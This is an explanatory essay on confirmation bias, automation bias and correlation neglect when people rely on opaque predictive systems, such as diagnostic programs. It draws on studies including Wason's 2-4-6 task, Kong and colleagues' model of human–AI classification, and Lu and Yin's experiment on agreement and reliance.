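# Confirmation bias and misplaced trust in opaque predictive systems

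## What do confirmation bias, opacity and "trusting the system" mean?

Predictive systems estimate things that people do not yet know, such as whether a patient has a disease, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a shape on a radar screen is hostile. Many people who act on these estimates cannot see how the system reached them or find out in time whether they are right. Psychologists have described two ways judgement goes wrong under these conditions. Confirmation bias leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe, and automation bias leads them to give an automated output more weight than it deserves.

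Suppose a doctor in a walk-in clinic examines a man with a cough and a fever and suspects pneumonia. She enters his age, temperature, breathing rate and her note on the sound of his chest into a program, which returns a high risk score. Because the score matches her suspicion, she prescribes antibiotics without ordering a chest X-ray. A busy clinician stops considering alternatives once the result from a usually dependable system matches what she already thinks, a pattern that *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists among the hazards of medical machine learning.

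The doctor may well be right about the man. Her *reliance* on the score is the weight she gives it in her decision, which can be too high (overreliance) or too low (underreliance). The program is an *opaque system* to her because she cannot follow how it gets from the four inputs to the number. The score is also an *unverifiable output* because, without an X-ray, she cannot establish today whether it is right. She is *trusting the system* if she accepts the score simply because the program produced it, without checking it or knowing how often the program has been right before. A colleague who accepts the same score because she has seen the program's error rate on similar patients is not trusting the system in this sense, even though she writes the same prescription. One of the inputs was the doctor's own reading of the chest, so her suspicion and the score rest partly on the same evidence.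 Treating them as two independent opinions is *correlation neglect*, which counts the shared evidence twice.

### Confirmation bias and the 2-4-6 task

Nickerson's (1998) review of the psychological evidence, *Confirmation Bias*, defines the bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor a belief, expectation or hypothesis one already has. His definition leaves out memory, although several of the studies he reviews concern it. Other definitions include memory, such as the one in FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, a glossary entry from an open-science teaching project. The wider sense (seeking, interpreting or remembering) is more useful here, since a doctor's confidence in a program depends partly on which of its past answers she remembers.

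Nickerson's review describes evidence for each form. Doctors tend to settle on one or a few diagnoses very early, which then influences what they look for. In an experiment on interpretation, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a test. Viewers who believed she came from a well-off home rated her ability above her grade level, while those who believed she came from a poor one rated it below. On memory, Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors were more likely to remember a statement as trial evidence if it fitted their verdict, even if nobody had presented it.

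The doctor makes an error of interpretation when she asks only whether a man with pneumonia would get a high score. He probably would, but she also needs to ask how often the program gives high scores to people without pneumonia. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio, and Nickerson cites several studies in which people consider only the first.

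Confirmation bias is mostly unwitting. Nickerson reserves the term for people who don't realize they are favoring one side, which excludes a barrister who knowingly argues one side of a case. The bias doesn't require a motive, since it also appears in people with nothing at stake.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. They tried to discover it by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set he told them whether it fit. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

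One first-year student wrote 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, then 20 22 24, then 1 3 5. All four sets conformed, and she announced that the rule was to add two each time. But the sets could not help her tell her rule from the true one, because they fit both. She gave three more wrong rules, each another way of describing equal steps, before she tried 1 4 9 and got the rule right after 17 minutes. A third-year student also began with even numbers in regular steps, but then wrote 2 6 8, which has unequal steps. It conformed, which ruled out equal steps as the rule. A set that got a "no", such as 6 4 2, would not have ruled out "going up in twos", because it breaks that rule as well as the true one.

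Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. These six had written eight sets on average, while the 22 students whose first announcement was wrong had written fewer than four. Students also did not always drop a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In more than half of the cases where Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student wrote still fitted it.

Many psychologists took this as proof that people avoid evidence against their beliefs. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argued that the students used a "positive test strategy", which means testing a hypothesis on cases you expect to fit it. Whether this uncovers a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. Wason designed his task so that every set that fits the guess "going up in twos" also fits the true rule,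 "increasing", which meant positive tests could not expose the mistake. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the positive test 1 3 5 would have exposed the mistake at once, while a student who tried only sets that broke her guess would never have found it.

Klayman and Ha then worked out which kind of test is likelier to catch an error when the tester does not know how the two sets overlap. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that truly have some property, and p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out. Write z⁺ for the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out lacks the property, and z⁻ for the chance that a case it passes over has the property. Then

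z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h).

If the hypothesis picks out roughly the right number of cases, p(h) is close to p(t) and the expression simplifies to z⁺ ≈ z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t). So whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property, a positive test is more likely than a negative one to prove the tester wrong. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a doctor suspects 100 patients, of whom 60 have it. An X-ray has a 40% chance of showing that she is wrong if she suspects the patient, and about a 4% chance (40 in 900) if she does not.

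This is a good defence of a common habit, but Klayman and Ha state its limits. Testing the suspected cases reveals false alarms but not missed cases. For a serious infectious disease, where a missed case does more harm than a needless treatment, they would emphasise examining people who tested negative. The defence also doesn't justify what the doctor in the clinic did, because it concerns which patients to examine and requires an examination that can reveal a mistake. An X-ray of the man with the cough would have been a positive test, and a strong one, but she relied on the score instead.

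### Opaque systems and outputs that nobody can check

The experimenter in Wason's study knew the rule the students were trying to find. But Wason warned, "In real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". A predictive system can look like such an authority, and opacity makes it harder for users to see whether they should treat it as one.

In a 2009 article on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that bear on whether to believe its result. He called the process essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Both definitions are relative to a person, so the engineer who wrote the pneumonia program may understand how it works even though the doctor cannot.

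In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep a system's workings secret, the user may lack the training to understand them, or the model may be so large and complex that even a trained reader with full access cannot turn its calculations into reasons a person could follow. Disclosure can address secrecy, and teaching can address the lack of training, but neither does much about scale. Challen and colleagues similarly distinguish older clinical software, which applies fixed rules and behaves predictably, from some machine-learning methods, particularly neural networks, whose predictions are inscrutable and whose errors are harder to detect.

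Opacity and difficulty of checking often occur together, but they are separate problems. Few writers know how a spell-checker works, but anyone can immediately check a flagged word in a dictionary. A forecast of rain for tomorrow takes a day to check. Some predictions can never be checked. Challen and colleagues imagine a system that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative care instead of curative treatment. If they die, the prediction looks correct, and no one will learn how they would have fared with curative treatment.

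People seem to judge their own accuracy better when they soon learn whether they were right. Professional weather forecasters are relatively well calibrated (rain falls on about 70% of the days to which they give a 70% chance), and Nickerson reports the usual explanation, that they get constant and immediate feedback. He also describes a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead in which doctors did far worse at estimating the probability of pneumonia. Much like the doctor above, they worked from a history and a physical examination at a walk-in clinic. Of the patients they gave an 80% to 90% chance of pneumonia, only about 20% had it on a chest X-ray. The two jobs differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that feedback is the cause.

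The X-rays in that study served as *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer that someone obtains without relying on the system or the user's first opinion. Ground truth can be unreliable in practice. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, a diagnosis that experts assign inconsistently. *Validation* compares a system's outputs with ground truth to find out whether they are accurate enough for a stated use. *External validation* does this with data from places, times or people other than those the builders used. A system's performance can change greatly on such data. Challen and colleagues cite a system for reading eye scans that worked well on images from one scanner but not on those from another, so its developers had to add a step to make the images comparable.

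Everyday practice rarely produces data good enough for this. A clinic that X-rays some of its patients learns the truth only about those patients, and a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Researchers call such outcomes *selective labels*. The doctor skipped the X-ray because she and the program agreed. If her colleagues do the same, the clinic will have the least evidence about the patients on whom doctor and program agreed.

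### Automation bias, and where it parts from confirmation bias

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the doctor prescribes antibiotics because of a falsely high score. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system failed to flag, as when the doctor sends a patient with pneumonia home because no alert appeared. Challen and colleagues note that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance for National Health Service staff, clinicians and other interviewees worried that people under pressure might come to read the absence of a flag as a sign of low risk.

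The guidance suggests time pressure and a lack of confidence in the task as causes of automation bias. Challen and colleagues add a related condition, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks and their shift is nearly over. Trusting the system can lead to automation bias, but either can occur without the other. A doctor who trusts a program blindly may happen to have a good one, whose output deserves the weight she gives it. Another may know the program's error rate and still, late at night, rely on it more than that rate warrants.

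Writers define confirmation bias differently. Health Education England uses "confirmation bias" only for uncritically accepting an output that agrees with the clinician, and "rejection bias" for dismissing, without due thought, one that contradicts her. Psychologists treat both as a single tendency to favour one's first opinion. Challen and colleagues class it as automation complacency when an output gains undue weight by confirming the user's assumptions. The psychologists' definition is the clearer one, because it shows when confirmation bias and automation bias work together and when they conflict. When the output agrees with the doctor, both incline her to accept it, confirmation bias because it suits her view and automation bias because a machine produced it. When the output disagrees, confirmation bias inclines her to keep her own answer and automation bias inclines her to give it up.

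| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output agrees with the user** | The user is right too. Both biases favour acceptance. The decision is sound, though her confidence may outrun the evidence. | The user is wrong too. Both biases favour acceptance, and nothing prompts a check. |
| **Output disagrees with the user** | The user is wrong. Automation bias favours the correction; confirmation bias favours rejecting it. | The user is right. Automation bias favours giving up a correct answer; confirmation bias favours keeping it. |

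The table assumes a yes-or-no question. With several possible diagnoses, a doctor and a program can disagree and both be wrong.

A user knows whether a system's output matches her own opinion (the row) but not whether it is correct (the column), and if she can't verify the output, she may never find out. Health Education England identifies the top right cell, where she agrees with a wrong output, as the clinical danger in confirmation bias, because one error compounds another. Errors in this cell are also the hardest for an observer to explain, since a doctor who accepts a wrong output that matches her opinion may have deferred to the program or to her own judgment. Experimenters who want to separate the two tendencies therefore need cases where the doctor and the program disagree. Even then, how often people override a system is hard to interpret. When the output is wrong (bottom right),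 a doctor who keeps her opinion does better than one who is open to changing it, but only someone who knows the correct answer can tell this case from one where the output is right (bottom left).

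## When does agreement from a system nobody can check count as evidence?

How strongly a matching output supports a user's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that output if the opinion is true divided by its probability if the opinion is false. Users of an opaque system seldom know either probability. They have to judge the system by its outputs, and when they cannot check those, they can only compare them with their own opinions.

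### A source of unknown quality

Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has pneumonia. She is new to the clinic, and as far as she knows, its diagnostic program is equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound program gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has pneumonia, and a worthless one does no better than a coin toss. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 such consultations.

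| | Program sound | Program worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, and the program agrees with her | 360 | 200 |
| No pneumonia, and the program agrees with her | 10 | 50 |
| Pneumonia, and the program disagrees | 40 | 200 |
| No pneumonia, and the program disagrees | 90 | 50 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, here means counting only the consultations in the rows that match what she saw. The program agrees with her in 620 consultations. The patient has pneumonia in 560 of the 620, so agreement should raise her confidence in the diagnosis from 80% to about 90%. The program is sound in 370 of the 620, so her confidence in the program should rise from 50% to about 60%. If the program disagrees, the same counting over the other 380 consultations lowers her confidence to about 63% in the diagnosis and 34% in the program.

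Trusting a source more because it agrees with you is therefore partly rational. The doctor has reason to think she is right, and a program that is usually right would usually agree with her (74% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin toss). The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann analyse witnesses in much this way in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their model, a witness either tells the truth or answers at random, so each report is evidence about both the claim and the witness's reliability.

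But everything the doctor learns about the program depends on her own opinion. If she were only 50% sure of pneumonia, a sound program would match her diagnosis half the time, as a coin flip would, so its agreement would give her no evidence about its quality.

Her doubts about the program also limit how much its output can influence her. If she knew it was 90% accurate, a disagreement would cut her confidence in pneumonia to 31%, and she ought to change her mind. Because she doesn't know its accuracy, a disagreement cuts her confidence only to 63%. If she treats every patient who more likely than not has pneumonia, she will treat this one whatever the output, and the program will affect only her confidence.

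All of this depends on the 80% being right. Suppose our doctor is as overconfident as those in the walk-in study that Nickerson describes. She feels 80% sure that each of ten patients has pneumonia, when only two do, and she never sees an X-ray. If she applies Bayes' rule correctly, each agreement multiplies her odds that the program is sound by 0.74/0.5, or 1.48, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.26/0.5, or 0.52. A sound program will agree with her about three times in ten, which leaves her 3% confident in it. A coin toss will agree about five times, which leaves her 21% confident. A program that makes the same mistake she does and reports pneumonia every time will leave her 98% confident, although it is wrong about eight of the ten patients.

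X-rays would fix this by showing her the truth about each patient, so her own opinion would no longer affect the calculation. A correct output would multiply the odds that the program is sound by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and an incorrect one would multiply them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The probability that the program is sound would then be about 98% if it got nine of ten patients right, and below 1% if it got five right.

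In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro model a market in which readers reasonably think better of a newspaper whose reports fit what they already believe, so newspapers slant their reports towards those beliefs to gain a reputation for quality. The slant shrinks when readers later get independent evidence of what happened. A company selling predictions that its customers can't check would have a similar incentive. In *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), Ulrike Hahn, Christoph Merdes and Momme von Sydow simulated otherwise ideal reasoners to compare judging a source by outcomes with judging it by whether its reports fit expectations. They also found conditions in which no strategy helps.

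### Evidence counted twice

So far the program's mistakes have been unrelated to the doctor's, but in practice the program and the doctor often work from the same findings. Suppose the doctor starts at even odds, and her examination moves her to odds of 4 to 1 that the patient has pneumonia. She types her findings into the program, which also arrives at 4 to 1. The program has added no evidence, so the right total is still 4 to 1, or 80%. If she treats the two results as independent, she multiplies the odds and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. If she skips the X-ray when she is more than 90% sure, this mistake would lead her to skip it.

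Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a rare disease that neither a doctor nor an AI system can diagnose confidently enough alone to justify treatment, although the two together can. For instance, if a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a positive finding from either source is 50 times as likely in patients who have it, one positive finding raises the probability of disease to about 5%. A second, independent positive finding raises it to about 71%, but one that merely repeats the first leaves it at about 5%.

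To allow for shared evidence, a user has to know which evidence the system used. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The score does not reflect how serious the current crime is, so judges have to factor that in themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score covers the current crime will leave it out. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Most such programs use criminal history, so a judge who raises her estimate because of a long record may be counting the record twice.

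Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this into a general model of a worker who answers yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. The evidence on each question consists of separate "cues". The worker sees some of the cues and the AI sees some, and the *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Each side adds up its cues into a log-likelihood ratio (the logarithm of the odds they support, starting from even), which the model calls ℓ_H for the human and ℓ_A for the AI. The worker then answers yes if

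w_H × ℓ_H + w_A × ℓ_A

is greater than zero. Her two weights depend on her *awareness* of the overlap, which runs from 0 (she thinks the AI's evidence is all new) to 1 (she knows exactly how much is shared), and on her *trust* β, a multiplier on the AI's evidence that equals 1 when she applies no discount.

A worker with full awareness and a trust of 1 combines the two sources as well as possible. If she and the AI are equally capable, she gives each a weight of 1/(1 + λ). If they share no cues (λ = 0), both weights are 1, and two reports with odds of 4 to 1 combine to 16 to 1. If they share all their cues (λ = 1), both weights are one half, and the combined odds stay at 4 to 1. If they share half their cues (λ = 0.5), both weights are two thirds, and the combined odds are about 6 to 1, or 86%. On average, this worker never does worse with the AI than without it. A worker with no awareness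 shows correlation neglect and uses ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A regardless of the overlap.

For this second worker, Kong and colleagues find three regions. In "complementarity" the worker with the AI is more accurate than either alone, in "impairment" she does better without it, and in "automation" the AI does better without her. Capability, written τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI, measures how informative each side's cues are, and working alone each is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AI impairs her if

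τ_A < τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2)/β,

which can happen only if the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2. The AI alone is more accurate once τ_A passes

τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)]/(4βλ).

Suppose the worker is right 76% of the time on her own and has a trust of 1. If the overlap is 30%, any AI that is less than about 86% accurate by itself helps her, and a more accurate one does better without her. If the overlap is 90%, an AI lowers her accuracy unless it is at least 74% accurate, and it does better without her once it is about 77% accurate.

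Inside the impairment region, a more capable AI can make its user less accurate. With 90% overlap, she already has nine of every ten cues the AI gains, and she now counts those cues twice and her remaining evidence once. Suppose a doctor hears a chest sound that makes pneumonia twice as likely, but has other evidence, which the program lacks, that makes it three times less likely. The correct total is 3 to 2 against pneumonia. The program uses only the chest sound and reports 2 to 1 in favour. If she counts the sound twice, she reaches 4 to 3 in favour and makes the wrong decision. The harm fades as the AI covers nearly all her evidence, because counting everything twice doesn't change which conclusion the evidence favours.

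Kong and colleagues' formulas imply that the loss of accuracy is small. When the AI in the 90% example improves from 59% to 65% accurate, the worker's accuracy falls from 75.4% to 75.1%. Even complete overlap lowers the accuracy of a worker with a trust of 1 by no more than about 1.4 percentage points. Double counting changes a yes-or-no answer only when the worker's private and shared evidence conflict. It has a much larger effect on confidence, as the jump from 80% to 94% showed, and confidence determines whether a doctor orders an X-ray.

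Distrust has mixed effects in the model. At 90% overlap, if the worker halves the weight she gives the AI, it stops harming her at 71% accuracy instead of 74%. But she also makes less use of a good AI, so at 50% overlap the AI starts to outperform her at 80% accuracy instead of 82%. A better AI does not necessarily overlap less with her. If AIs improve by drawing more cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap is the share of the pool that she already has, however many cues the AI draws.

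Kong and colleagues measured awareness and trust in real people using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis used 2,199 answers from workers who had first answered alone and stated their confidence. Help from an AI raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%. With GPT-4o they reached 85%, less than the 88% the model scored alone. With Llama they reached about 80%, and the model alone scored 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

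Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the ideal weight (trust of 0.285, 95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Their estimate of the workers' awareness of overlap is much less certain. The data rule out workers who ignored overlap completely, but there was too little overlap to show how much of it they noticed. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and across subjects it ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning. At a trust of 0.285, the model predicts impairment only when overlap exceeds about 86%. ChatBench therefore gives good evidence that these workers underused a strong AI, but no evidence on whether a better AI can make people less accurate.

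Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule for cases where a worker and the AI disagreed. It chose the answer more likely to be correct, based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and accuracy rose by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues explain this by saying that workers could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning, which the rule could not do. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

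Radiologists share far more evidence with an AI than these workers did, because both examine the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists assess cases with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions did not always improve diagnoses, and Amin and colleagues note that they made diagnoses worse in some cases. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, as the ChatBench workers did, and they also treated its predictions as independent of that reading. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both.

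### The gas gauge that confirms itself

Kong and colleagues could estimate trust and overlap because they had the correct answers. A user without correct answers may be tempted to treat the system's own outputs as its track record. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, discusses a puzzle about this that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's gas gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. One day she sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right that time. She does the same every day, whatever the reading. After some weeks she has a long list of correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

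Vogel aimed this at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, so on this theory she is justified in believing both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full. It follows that the reading was correct, and a long run of correct readings is normally good evidence that a gauge is reliable, but she never looked inside the tank. Philosophers call this reasoning "bootstrapping". In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before a person has reason to think the source reliable. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* sets out his version, in which a person looks at a series of cards, notes each time that the card looks red and is red, and concludes that her colour vision is reliable.

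Titelbaum objects that Roxanne knew beforehand that she would record a match whatever the gauge read. If the gauge was reliable, her method would supposedly justify her in believing so, and if it wasn't, her method would give her no sign of it. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and argues that a correct theory of justification cannot allow one, because a test can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. He compares Roxanne to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he has none. The king learns nothing from the stories, even if they are all true.

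The doctor who was 80% sure of pneumonia did slightly better than Roxanne. She had formed an opinion before she saw the output, and there was a 38% chance that the program would contradict it, so the program could have failed her test. If she had started without an opinion, as Roxanne did with her tank, she would have learned nothing about the program from its output.

Some philosophers accept a form of bootstrapping. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston held that a track record based on perception can justify us in believing that perception is reliable, provided we can have justified perceptual beliefs without first justifying our trust in perception. Titelbaum mentions James Van Cleve's argument that a theory that forbids all bootstrapping leads to scepticism. Both arguments have some force for eyesight, since we can hardly test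 all our senses without using any of them. They matter much less for a gas gauge or a diagnostic program, because Roxanne can put a dipstick in the tank and the doctor can order an X-ray.

A clinic can repeat Roxanne's mistake without anyone noticing. Suppose the program gives 100 patients a high score, and their doctors accept the scores, write "pneumonia" in the records and prescribe antibiotics. A year later, an auditor compares the scores with the recorded diagnoses and finds that they match in all 100 cases. The audit looks like a validation study, but the scores and diagnoses would match even if only 60 of the patients had had pneumonia, because the doctors based the diagnoses on the scores.

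### Relying on a system without understanding it

A proper track record does not settle whether a user also needs to understand how the system works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation even though no one could follow all its steps. Under their theory, "computational reliabilism", a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a simulation that produces trustworthy results most of the time.

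Because nobody can inspect every step, evidence of reliability has to come from outside the computation. Durán and Formanek name four sources of it:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation against measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that recur in many different models;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
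- expert knowledge.

They rank verification and validation above expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but offer no measure of how much reliability each source provides.

Under ordinary reliabilism, Roxanne could rely on her gauge without any reason to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more. A scientist may believe a reliable simulation's results without surveying its steps, but if she claims a particular check shows the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons for trusting the check. Those reasons may need support in turn. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for example, can mislead if the random-number generator that sets its starting positions isn't really random. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

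Two of their sources run into the difficulties already described. For robustness analysis, they cite a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represents individual people and another that represents travel between populations. Both simulations used the same initial and boundary conditions. If those conditions were wrong, the simulations could agree and both be mistaken, so treating their agreement as two independent confirmations would neglect correlation. Verification has a different weakness. There may be no equations of pneumonia against which to check a program that learned from patient records, so its reliability would have to be established mostly through validation.

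Durán later applied the theory to medical AI with the philosopher Karin Jongsma. According to Ganapini's summary in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), they hold that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output but is rarely enough to justify acting on it. The doctor still has to interpret the output using knowledge of the patient, and needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. Ganapini objects that their indicators of reliability remain unclear.

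In a 2019 essay on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London made the strongest case for putting accuracy first. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) summarize his argument and reply to it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood, but both drugs work. London holds that patients similarly need accurate diagnoses more than they need doctors who can explain them, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler puts patients at risk. He says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk.

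London's argument matters in practice only if a model that people can understand is less accurate than an opaque one. Rudin calls it a myth that it must be. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did. She also reports that a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

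Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests. She grants that deep learning has brought large gains on images, though she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite other work in which simplifying a model did reduce its accuracy. It therefore makes sense to compare interpretable and black-box models on each task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule of Rudin's that would require this comparison for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Nobody could use a black box for such a decision without first proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the paper, the rule would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all these decisions.

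Hatherley and colleagues raise a different objection to London's argument, one that holds even if the black box is more accurate. Patients benefit only through what doctors do with an output. A doctor may ignore a program she distrusts because she can't follow it, or may misread its output and act on it wrongly. In one study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI only to point out suspicious regions for them to examine themselves, and said it didn't have to be very accurate. A less accurate model might therefore do patients more good. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs the same kind of evidence that London asks for, a comparison of patients' outcomes under each model.

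Some developers try to avoid the choice by adding a second model that explains the black box after the fact. Rudin replies that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, since one that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues add that an explanation describes how a model reached its answer, which is not a reason to think the answer is correct. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand a system and make a clinician and an AI more accurate together. Experiments on users can test whether explanations do this.

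Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue in *Beyond Explainability* that regulators should concentrate on validating systems before and after they go into use, while still requiring explanations where these add little burden and bring clear benefits. They point out that an explainable system can still be unreliable, and they would keep it out of high-stakes work until someone has validated it. They concede that researchers don't yet know how far systems that keep changing can be validated.

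London is right that a user can reasonably rely on a system she doesn't understand, but the aspirin comparison supports such reliance only for the use on which the evidence was collected. Rich Caruana and colleagues, for instance, studied a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. The prediction was sound as a forecast of deaths under existing care. But a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients, and the track record alone would not have revealed the danger. Interpretability is most useful for catching such mismatches, and for showing a user which of her own findings the system has already counted.

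### What a track record has to contain

A track record needs ground truth, just as Roxanne needed a dipstick. For the pneumonia program, that means X-rays read by someone who has seen neither the program's score nor the doctor's first opinion. A reader who knows that both point to pneumonia might see it in a doubtful image, and the track record would again depend partly on the judgments it is supposed to test.

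The record must also include cases that could have shown the system to be wrong. The simplest remedy for selective labels is to X-ray some randomly chosen patients from every group, including those with low scores and those on whom the doctor and the program agree.

To find out what the program adds, the clinic has to record the doctor's opinion before she sees the output and her decision afterwards, because accuracy alone won't show it. Kong and colleagues need four items to estimate trust and overlap: the human's judgement alone, the AI's judgement alone, the human's judgement with the AI's help, and the correct answer. The recorded cases should also match the decisions that will rely on them in the kind of patient, the version of the program and how it is used.

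Finally, someone has to check enough cases. Ten X-rays were plenty to tell a 90% accurate program from a coin toss, but the difference in accuracy is usually smaller in practice. Suppose a doctor and a program agree on a diagnosis of pneumonia for 300 patients a year, and the clinic X-rays 30 of them at random. If all 30 X-rays show pneumonia, the clinic can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten of the shared diagnoses are wrong.

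## Do people trust a system more when it agrees with them?

People rely more on a system that has agreed with them, at least when they have no other evidence of how good it is. This alone does not show confirmation bias, because a doctor who applied Bayes' rule would also think better of a program that shared her opinions. An experimenter can test for bias by telling people how accurate the system is. They can then learn almost nothing more about its quality from whether it agrees with them, so any extra trust in an agreeing system is unwarranted. Alternatively, she can measure how often the people themselves are right, calculate how much agreement should raise their trust, and see whether it rises more than that. Both methods need questions with known answers, which some of the experiments on this subject lack.

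### Agreement in place of a track record

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 online workers to predict the outcomes of real speed dates. For each date, a worker read 22 facts, predicted whether one person wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and gave a final answer. For the first 20 questions, Lu and Yin chose ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. They scripted the model's predictions to agree with the majority answer on 8, 14 or 20 of these questions, depending on the worker's group. In every group the model was right on 14 of the 20, and no worker learned which answers were right.

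All the workers saw the same predictions on the last ten questions, so differences in reliance had to come from their earlier experience. Workers whose model had agreed with them on all 20 earlier questions were more likely to switch to its answer when it disagreed than those whose model had agreed on eight. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Workers also rated the more agreeable model as more accurate, competent and reliable.

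The workers' confidence in their answers to the first 20 questions was misplaced, because the majority answer was right on only 14 of them. A worker who always gave the majority answer would have agreed with a perfect model only 14 times. A model that agreed with her all 20 times had repeated her six mistakes, while the model that agreed eight times was right on all six questions she got wrong and wrong on six that she got right. If she had known her own accuracy, she would have had good reason to prefer a model that agreed 14 times to one that agreed eight times, but no reason to prefer one that agreed 20 times.

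Lu and Yin found a significant difference in reliance only between the groups with 8 and 20 agreements. The workers may therefore have reasoned sensibly but started with too much confidence in their own judgment, like the doctor who ended up 98% sure of a program that shared her mistake. Either way, they relied most on the model that was least able to correct their mistakes.

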